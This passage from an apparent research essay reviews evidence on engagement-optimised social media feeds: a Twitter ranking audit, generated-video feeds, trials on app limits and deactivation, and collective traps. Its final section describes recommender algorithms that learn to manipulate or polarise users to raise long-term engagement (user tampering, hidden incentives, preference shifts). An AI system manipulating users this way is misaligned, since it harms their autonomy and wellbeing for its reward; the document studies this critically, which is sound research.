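The company in the model, like the charity that took over the video app, wants only to make its users happy. It fails because it treats their behavior as evidence of what they want. Real companies are somewhat aware of this distinction. Thompson (2017) reported that Facebook thought of every user as having two identities, one of them a "behavioral self" consisting of clicks and likes.

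The model is too optimistic in assuming that the user can predict how much she will get out of a visit, so that she never loses on average. Someone who underestimates how hard it will be to stop could do much worse. If *p* were 0.95 and *v* were 2, she would view 29 posts at a net loss of 9. If she expected to do better next time, she would return the next day, and the company would mistake her for a satisfied customer. Long experiments can catch some of this. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Few tests run that long, though, because a company makes many other changes in the meantime.

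### An audit of Twitter

These models describe what could happen. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether a real ranker gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what the chronological feed would have shown. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from, and answered questions about each tweet: what emotions its author expressed, what emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

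The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
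| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's experiments had found that its ranker made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues found that people preferred the tweets it chose by only 0.06 SD, which roughly means that people would prefer a ranked tweet to a chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological feed. These results are roughly what we would expect from the sum of value and pull when pull dominates, and the political result looks like a case where the two conflict.

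The researchers then simulated a different ranker by taking the 20 or so tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection, and they left readers happier. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because the ranker dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. Some people say they want to see these attacks when asked, so they don't click on them only by reflex.

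The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's ranker had already picked. A platform with millions of posts might have civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated each tweet right after reading it, so the ratings have the same weakness as those in the charity's video app.

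### When the failure has nothing to do with reward

X covers every reason to respond to a post other than its value, and only some of these reasons involve the user's wanting or liking. If Ruth's thumb slips and opens an advert, the app records a click even though no reward response led her to it. TikTok gives a lot of weight to whether people watch a video to the end, which favours very short videos, partly because they end before anyone can leave. Both are ordinary proxy failures, like the broken timer in the two-clip example.

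Sometimes the company misreads the signal. Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like because, according to Nieman Lab (2021), it thought they showed that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. An "angry" reaction does show that, but people often click it to object to the post. In Myanmar, users took "haha" on a serious post as an insult, yet it earned the same points as "love". Ruth might write a long comment under the article about race because she thinks it is wrong and wishes she had never seen it. The ranker would then show her more articles like it.

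The same comment could also be a sign of wanting. Perhaps Ruth enjoys the fight, returns six times that evening to see who has replied, and is annoyed with herself in the morning. If the feed selected the article because articles like it have this effect on people like her, the case meets the working definition of human wireheading. The logs might look almost identical in the two cases. We can't distinguish them using the Twitter audit either, because Milli and colleagues asked readers whether they were angry but not whether they felt an urge to keep reading.

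Misread signals are easier to fix than signals that accurately record a user's strong attraction to something she doesn't value. In 2020, Facebook planned to filter deleted and single-character comments out of its metric and to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Such changes don't help a user whose attraction the metric already recorded accurately. To help her, the ranker would need some other signal of what she values.

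### Feeds of generated video

A ranker can choose only from what exists. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the supply of online content is already so large that the party host might as well be engineering his chips to be irresistible. Software that generates videos could go further by adding more candidates. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, going from 500 candidates to a million would raise the value of the top post from 1.4 to 2.2 and its pull from 5.4 to 8.7. A generator that learned which features hold people's attention could aim for those features directly, without making a million videos, as the image-evolving program did with the monkeys' visual cells.

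The best-known attempt at such a feed was OpenAI's Sora app, which launched in September 2025 with a vertical feed of AI-generated clips much like TikTok's. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes it as an attempt to capture the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract. That is a news agency's view of the commercial aim, and it doesn't tell us which actions the ranker predicted or how it weighted them. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* reports that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million by February. OpenAI announced the app's closure on 24 March 2026. Vice's *OpenAI Just Killed Its Sora AI Short Video Generator* (2026) quotes a company statement that cited growing demand for computing power and a shift towards robotics research.

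Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, scrolled for three hours one Saturday, and deleted it. The headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) claims that OpenAI closed Sora "for the same reason", but the article's summary says that Sora used too much computing power. The download figures don't suggest an irresistible product either, although they count new installations, not how long existing users stayed.

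By October 2025, Meta had its own feed, called Vibes. Dorn (2025) reviewed it in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* and was somewhat sceptical that the TikTok model could work when almost everyone involved was a bot.

On Sora, people still decided what to make by typing a prompt. The software produced a clip and the feed distributed it, so the generator's role was roughly that of a camera on TikTok. A generator trained on each viewer's watch time would make videos without anyone writing a prompt. It would also have to make a great many videos that only one person would watch, and computing costs were already a problem when thousands of people could watch the same clip.

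## What experiments show about users of social media feeds

If feeds wirehead many of their users, those users should spend more time on feeds than they would endorse and lose little when they cut down. Economists have tested both predictions by paying people to use social media less, letting them lock their own apps, and paying them to leave a platform.

### Limits and bonuses

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song followed 1,933 American adults for about three months in 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined. When asked about their phone use in general, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and nearly everyone else said too much. Those who said too much would have liked to cut their use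 by 34% on average.

People say this about many habits, so the experimenters looked for behaviour to back it up. They let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app locked when the time ran out. Depending on their group, participants who wanted more time could get it immediately, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

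Participants earned nothing by setting limits, but 78% still had one in the final weeks that was tight enough to reduce their usual use. Over 12 weeks, the limits cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they could stop whenever they liked.

About half of the time people saved went to other apps on the same phone, where they had set fewer limits. They may have been happier with how they spent it there, or they may have just been satisfying the same urge to pick up the phone with different apps.

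To test separately for habit, the experimenters offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from the six apps over three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. So using an app less now makes people use it less later, which economists call habit formation.

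The limits are the evidence that people use these apps more than they want to, and the bonus shows that the extra use leads to more use later. A habit like this is not a problem in itself, since a pianist paid to skip practice for three weeks might also play less for a while afterwards.

Participants predicted the lingering effect of the bonus quite accurately. They also knew about the bonus three weeks before it began, and starting to break the habit then would have made the money easier to earn, but they barely did so. They seem to have understood the habit but not taken it into account when they picked up the phone.

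### How 22 minutes became 31%

The study is best known for its estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Allcott and colleagues did not observe this directly. They calculated it with a model in which each person carries a stock of habit, *s*, that builds up with use, *x*, and fades over time:

*s*(next period) = ρ(*s* + *x*)

The person also plans how much to use the apps. When the time comes, she acts as if each hour of use were worth γ dollars more to her than it was when she made the plan, where γ is the temptation.

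The bonus, which put a price of $2.50 on each hour of use, cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar of the hourly price. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If the limits removed all of the temptation, then γ, the strength of that temptation, is 24/22, or about $1.09 an hour.

The rate at which the bonus's effect fades shows how strong the habit is. An extra minute a day for three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day over the next three weeks, 0.10 over the three after that, and so on, for a total of 0.49. If the temptation never goes away, each extra minute leads to another 0.49 minutes through habit, which lead to another 0.24, and so on. This adds up to 1/(1 − 0.49), or 1.96 minutes. Habit therefore raises the 24 minutes to about 48, which is 31% of 153.

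About half of the 31% therefore depends on the model's account of habit, and one result of the trial counts against that account. If it were right, the limits would have reduced use more and more as the old habit wore off, but their effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habit responds differently to limits and to payments.

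Other assumptions make the 31% estimate too low. People often overrode their limits, so the limits can't have removed all the temptation. The participants were also unusual, since they had answered an advert on Facebook or Instagram and the surveys walked them through setting limits. For this group in 2020, a fair estimate seems to be between a sixth and a third of use.

The effect varied widely around the average. According to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day, or over 11 hours a week, for 13%.

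For the average participant, the estimated loss was only about 22 cents a day. People cut minutes they cared little about, and Allcott and colleagues stress that someone can overuse a product and still benefit a lot from it. If this is wireheading, it affects only the last half hour of most people's daily use.

### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Several trials measured whether people felt better when they used social media less. In the best known of the earlier trials, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day.

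Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a far larger deactivation experiment before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivation. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Meta's researchers worked on the study, but the company could not block publication.

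The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD). The trials used different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Trial | What people gave up | People analysed | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone bonus, 2020 | 56 minutes a day of six apps, for three weeks | 1,933 in both phone trials | +0.09 SD |
| Phone limits, 2020 | 22 minutes a day of six apps | as above | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |
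| Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, for four weeks | 1,637 | +0.09 SD |
| Facebook, 2020 | Facebook, for five extra weeks | 17,802 | +0.060 SD |
| Instagram, 2020 | Instagram, for five extra weeks | 13,480 | +0.041 SD |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move the median person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average psychological intervention, such as a course of therapy or mindfulness, improves well-being by 0.27 SD, so the effect of leaving Facebook was about 22% as large and that of leaving Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result is also not statistically significant after the researchers' correction for the many other outcomes they examined. In the phone trial, the gain came mainly from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

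People who gave up social media, which they had been using for a large part of every day, felt slightly better on average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hours of use measure how much good a product does, and it is what we would expect if the products were wireheading their users.

Software on some participants' phones showed that all of the time freed from Instagram, and about three quarters of that freed from Facebook, went to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. So the Instagram trial mostly compared Instagram with other apps. If TikTok wireheads people as much as Instagram does, the trial would show no effect, even if leaving both would do people a lot of good. It would also show no effect if people simply found something equally good to do.

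The participants may also not be typical. Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study, and anyone who would have badly missed Instagram could refuse the $25 a week.

Under the wireheading account, heavier users should have gained more from leaving the platforms, but Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between people whose use was above the median and those whose use was below it. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram gained the most, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits public worries about young women and Instagram, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and comparing enough subgroups will usually turn up a large effect by chance.

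The seven earlier trials that kept people off social media for at least a week found an average gain of 0.11 standard deviations. Results of the individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and the highest came from a one-week trial with only 140 people.

Studies that compare heavy users of social media with light ones can mislead about its effects. Sceptics often cite them instead of experiments, since many of the correlations they report between screen use and well-being are small or null. A 2022 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues covered 226 such studies. Lonely people may turn to social media because they are lonely, which would make it look harmful, while people with many friends may use it to keep up with them, which would make it look beneficial. When Allcott and colleagues applied such methods to their own participants, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and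 sometimes had the wrong sign.

A correlation, whether null or strong, is weak evidence about whether feeds are harmful. The sceptics seem to be right about the size of the effect on the average adult's mood over a few weeks. But an experiment in which people leave Facebook for five weeks can't measure the effects of having used it for ten years.

### Staying because everyone else does

Suppose Leila's friends arrange their weekends on Instagram. She would rather they all used something else, but if she were the only one to leave, she would miss the invitations. So she checks the app every day, even though she wishes it didn't exist.

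Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested how common this is with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked what payment students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, under various conditions. To make the answers honest, the experimenters would draw a price at random and hold some students to what they had said. These are the averages for people who used the platform:

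| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, with others at the university also offered money to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A month of TikTok is worth $55 to its average user when the alternative is going without it while everyone else has it, which is the usual comparison. When the alternative is a campus where nobody has it, the same month is worth minus $24. The difference of $79 is roughly the cost of being the only one left out. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

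*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of the students would prefer a world without map apps, so they weren't just tired of their phones. Their answers about TikTok are less consistent. About 60% of its users would pay for the joint shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. For Instagram, 46% would pay for the shutdown and 57% would prefer a world without the app. Perhaps a month off together appeals to people who don't want the app gone for good. The shutdown was also hypothetical for most of the students, since it would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two thirds of the students at a university. Those asked about Instagram put the chance of this at about 45%.

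This differs from wireheading because Instagram needn't raise Leila's wanting or liking. She is right to use it because her friends do, and she would still say so however long she thought about it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that such a trap can catch fully rational people with perfect self-control.

The remedies differ as well. A daily limit would help someone who can't stop scrolling, but it would only make Leila miss more invitations. She would be better off if everyone left at once. A social trap doesn't explain why participants in the phone trial wanted limits on only their own use, so at least some of their overuse must have another cause.

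Among students who kept using a platform they wanted shut down, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, takes this to show that people stay "not because they are addicted". That goes too far, because some students did give addiction as their reason, and the same person can both fear missing out and be unable to stop scrolling.

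### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Economists call something addictive if it is habit-forming and people have trouble controlling their use of it. By that definition, the phone trial found addiction. Clinicians usually ask for more. The DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, marked by persistent gambling despite harmful consequences and by difficulty controlling it. It does not recognise social media addiction, and researchers in different fields still disagree about how to define it. (The World Health Organization does list a gaming disorder.)

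Allcott and colleagues say in their 2026 brief that the clinical features of gambling disorder closely match the two features in the economic definition. The match is good for loss of control, but the economic definition doesn't require serious harm, so someone who regrets 20 minutes of scrolling a day could meet it without having a condition a doctor would treat.

Questionnaires can overstate addiction. In the phone trial, 84% of participants often or always had at least one of seven signs of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one of nine signs of severe addiction. But one of the moderate signs was checking the phone immediately on waking, as most people who use it as an alarm clock do. Each severe sign applied to only 11% of participants on average, and having one of the nine is far from enough to indicate a disorder.

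"Overuse" describes what most participants reported better than "addiction" does. Some of the people losing more than 100 minutes a day may well be clinically addicted, but the trial did not diagnose anyone. Whether they are addicted matters to doctors and to plaintiffs who allege that companies designed their platforms to be addictive. It matters less here, because a feed could wirehead someone for 20 minutes a day without addicting her.

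### How much of the overuse comes from ranking

The phone trial varied prices and limits, and the deactivation trials varied access. In all of them, people who opened a feed saw posts the ranker had chosen. The effects therefore combine the influence of the ranker with that of notifications, messages from friends, boredom and having a phone always within reach. They don't show how much of the overuse was due to the ranker's selections, and the working definition of human wireheading depends on that.

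Ranking makes people spend more time on a feed, and the audit of Twitter suggests that they get little they prefer in return. In a 2023 study from the same project as the large deactivation trial, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. But the study was mainly about politics, and the fall in use doesn't show how much of the lost time people would have endorsed.

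Other evidence suggests that ranking is only part of the explanation. When participants in the phone trial set their own limits, they restricted Facebook most, by about 20 minutes a day, followed by web browsers at 10 minutes, YouTube at 8 and Instagram at 6. Browsers don't rank content themselves, although they can open sites that do. Messaging, which usually has no ranker, was also among the things people most wanted to cut down on.

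A social network can make people feel worse even without a ranked feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed. They found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, which is more than the large trial's estimate for leaving Facebook.

An experiment could measure how much of people's overuse comes from ranking by randomly giving them a ranked or a chronological feed, then letting a random subset of each group set limits on their use. If the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day among people with the ranked feed and by 15 among those with the chronological feed, ranking would account for 7 of the 22 minutes of overuse, or about a third.

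Without such an experiment, the 31% estimate can't be read as the effect of algorithms. If it is right about overuse, it is an upper limit on what ranking contributed through overuse for those participants in 2020, and the true contribution was probably much lower. Ranking's contribution may have grown since then, because short videos have become much more popular. Leila might look for her friends' posts whatever order they appear in, but a feed of strangers' clips depends on a ranker to choose which ones she sees.

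## How a recommender can learn to change its users

A ranker can raise engagement by finding clips that suit a user's tastes, or by changing her tastes so they are easier to suit. In the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, a person's choices narrowed even though the AI wasn't planning for that. A ranker could also change its users because the change increases its own reward. Whether training favours this depends largely on how far into the future the objective counts reward.

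### A cost now for more viewing later

Suppose Owen has broad tastes and watches four clips per visit when the feed suits him. If the feed showed him only celebrity feuds, he would watch two, because he wouldn't know who the celebrities were. After five such visits he would know them, and from then on he would watch six feud clips per visit.

A ranker that maximises viewing on the current visit will never show Owen the feuds, because four is more than two. Now suppose that it maximises viewing over all future visits, with a discount factor γ for each visit of delay, as in the tampering proof. Then the totals are:

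serving his present tastes = 4/(1 − γ)

starting with five visits of feuds = 2(1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ) + 6γ⁵/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor, γ | Present tastes | Feuds first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (this visit only) | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16.6 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 43.6 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 101.9 |

Showing Owen the feuds yields more discounted reward when γ⁵ is more than a half, which means γ is above about 0.87. If it took ten visits to change him, γ would have to be above 0.93, so slow changes increase the total reward only over a long horizon.

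The ranker only has to learn, by trial and error on similar users, that heavy viewing tends to follow a run of feuds. It doesn't need a theory of Owen's mind, and its total doesn't include whether he is better off.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result for a simplified user who can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, changing the user always yields more total reward over a long enough horizon.

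Shortening the horizon doesn't remove the problem. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets the next click but leads users to distrust the recommendations. A ranker that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing clickbait, while one that looks further ahead stops choosing it. The researchers say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

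### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions to maximise long-term engagement. Their paper, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyses this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram includes the user's interests and opinions, which the system never observes directly.

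Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

A recommendation can therefore lead to reward along two routes:

- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
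- recommendation → the user's interests → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to raise its reward by recommending things that match users' existing interests. If recommendations affect those interests, the system can also tamper with them. Tampering is "learnable" if some change of interests would also raise the reward. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations couldn't affect interests.

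Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish changing users from tampering with a reward function. When a recommender changes a user, the rule that turns clicks into reward stays intact, and the user is part of the environment the system acts on. Several proposed fixes for reward tampering would fail here because they require that users' hidden interests have no effect on what the system observes, and clicks depend on those interests. Another fix would reward the system for the engagement it could expect from the user's original preferences. But someone who became interested in politics on her own would then keep getting a feed based on her old interests.

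They then ran a simulation in which a program made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each time a partisan user saw a post from the other side, they became more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies a finding from research on real social media users that seeing opposing views can increase polarisation.

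The program used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With partisan users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side they were on. It then showed them mostly the other side's posts in the second quarter, and their own side's posts in the second half. Showing the strong-left user the other side's posts loses about two clicks in the second quarter, because the user clicks on each of those seven or eight posts 10% of the time instead of 40%. If those posts make the user as polarised as the simulation allows, the last 15 posts bring about 11 clicks instead of 6. The program didn't use this strategy on the centrist user, because nothing in the simulation could polarise a centrist.

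A crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training runs still settled on the polarising strategy. But the similar rewards suggest that a company in this position would lose little by forbidding that strategy.

The simulation shows that software can find and use a way of changing people if one exists. Because the researchers programmed the polarising effect into the simulated users, the result doesn't show that real people can be changed this way.

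### Incentives that selection can reveal

Training a ranker only on the next click can fail to prevent this, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing its readers' interests, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving those readers away makes the recommender more accurate without changing anyone's tastes.

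A recommender has an incentive to change its users if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the training procedure gives the recommender no way to learn of this benefit, for instance because training leaves out the later effects of its choices. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

The test for this was a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the program half a point now but loses it a full point on the next turn. A program trained only on its present reward should always defect, and with a basic training method nearly all the programs did.

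The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now cooperated, although each was still learning only from its present reward. Having cooperated on the previous turn helped a program's score when the procedure compared them, so cooperators tended to survive. Q-learning programs also cooperated in three of five runs without this selection, even with γ set to zero.

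In a toy simulation of a news recommender, readers' interests shifted by design. Population-based training made predictions more accurate and also made those interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. The training made the shift larger only among recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate.

Companies also select among programs. When a platform tests two versions of its ranker for two months and keeps the one that brings more people back, the result includes the effects of any changes each version caused in its users during that time. Krueger and colleagues did not study such tests, which involve far fewer rounds of selection than their experiments. Still, a ranker trained only on clicks may have been selected for its longer-term effects.

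The researchers also tried regularly moving each program to a different copy of its environment, so that any change a program made would benefit another program instead. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

### Predicting a shift before release

Researchers can also estimate how a ranker would change people's preferences before deploying it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers how users' preferences changed and predicts how they would change under a new ranker.

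Someone then has to decide which changes are acceptable. One proposal defines two "safe shifts" and treats any large departure from them as suspect. The first is no change at all. The second is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly selected content, which roughly approximates having no recommender.

They tested the idea on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain preferences, so a ranker could gain by moving users towards those preferences. The table shows the engagement that three rankers earned and how their choices would have scored under the two safe alternatives.

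| Preferences used for scoring | Next-step ranker | Long-horizon ranker | Long-horizon ranker with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon ranker had the highest engagement, but the content it showed people had no value to them when judged by their initial preferences. The next-step ranker shifted people's preferences in the same direction, but less far. Penalising departures from the safe shifts lowered the long-horizon ranker's engagement by about 30%. The penalised ranker's three scores had a high sum, as expected, because the researchers trained it on those scores.

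Calculating these figures requires knowing the simulated users' real preferences, and no company has that knowledge about its own users. When the researchers instead used the learned model both to train the rankers and to score them, the unpenalised ranker's estimated sum was 7.17, although the true figure was 3.36. The estimate for the penalised ranker was close, at 15.15 against 15.52. The estimates therefore showed which ranker was worse but missed much of the damage. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon ranker would manipulate people, and that real settings may differ.

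Ashton and Franklin's objection to such methods applies here too, because the penalty would also count against a recommender that introduced someone to a composer she came to love.

### Whose preferences should count

The 2024 framework of Carroll and colleagues addresses what a system should maximise when it can change how people judge it. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them breaks even after two theories, so it will convert him if it plans ahead for three or more.

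They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the user does the judging.

| Objective | Who judges | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Locks in old preferences, or serves them after the user has changed |
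| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping the user do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | May allow almost nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user now, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen by the designer | Somebody has to choose, perhaps wrongly |
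| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | May allow only inaction |

Basing recommendations on a user's initial preferences is not always safe, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system based on his original ambition would keep encouraging him anyway.

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the user would find it at least as good as having no system. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that no other improves on for every version. Bob's two versions disagree about conspiracy theories, so the system does nothing.

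They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a handful of small examples, which prove that each objective can fail but not that it fails in most real uses. However, the examples assume that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences change, and a real designer would have a harder problem without that knowledge.

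### Long-horizon recommenders in use

Companies run recommenders that optimize for outcomes beyond the next click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one at YouTube trained by reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes podcast recommendations at Spotify designed around outcomes several weeks or months away.

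Recommenders described as optimizing for the "long term" sometimes plan only a short way ahead. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a reinforcement-learning ranker with a one-step ranker in a test involving 40 million users of a video platform. With the reinforcement-learning ranker, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number of "long" watches (at least ten seconds) rose by 15.81%. But it planned only within a single session, which leaves little time to change anyone's tastes.

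Gains over longer periods are much smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that tries to increase the lifetime value of each pairing of a viewer with a creator on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The system raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that at Pinterest, where people save images ("Pins"), a ranker trained on return visits to saved Pins increased clicks on them by about 1% over two months.

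Pinterest has since described a broader system in the most detail. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ideal objective, the discounted sum of a user's future returns to the site. Returns are too rare and too hard to attribute to any one Pin, so the engineers looked for behaviour within a day that predicts them. The ranker now scores a Pin higher for saves and downloads later in the session, and lower if people open it and leave almost at once. Ordinary prediction models estimate these behaviours, and the system adds the estimates to its predictions of immediate engagement.

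Rewarding downloads and screenshots later in the session raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and total time in the app by 0.10%. The first version of the penalty for quick exits improved the overall figures, but it reduced retention among less frequent users over a longer period. The engineers then set a separate time limit for those users.

One of Pinterest's rewards is specifically for moving people beyond their established interests. During training, an example counts double if the user engaged with a Pin unlike anything in her history. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. If someone who has only saved recipes starts saving garden designs, the system may have given her a new interest or found one she already had. Wang and colleagues measure engagement and retention, which can't distinguish between the two.

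### Whether any real system does this

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The industry studies above don't measure this either, because they report behaviour without testing whether a ranker gained by changing users' tastes. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting political beliefs, but explicitly did not claim that real systems were doing this, or even that existing ones could. There appears to be no published demonstration of a real recommender exploiting preference change.

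Lasting changes in behaviour aren't enough to show that a recommender has changed its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that persuasion or novelty alone couldn't explain this, and that the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds accordingly. Someone looking only at the users' behaviour might have concluded that their tastes had changed.

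People may also resist or recover. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and who return towards their old opinions when they cut down on recommendations. Surveys suggest that some real users choose content strategically. Recovery could greatly reduce the ranker's incentive to change users. If Owen had a 10% chance of going back to his old tastes after each feud-filled visit, the plan to convert him would be worth about 38 clips at a γ of 0.9. Serving his present tastes is worth 40, so the ranker would keep doing that.

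The gains at Kuaishou and Pinterest are also too small to suggest a powerful method of reshaping users. In the 2022 simulation, by contrast, the long-horizon ranker earned 31% more engagement than the next-step one. The comparison is loose because mature products have less room to improve, and an average gain of 0.1% could still include large changes in a few people.

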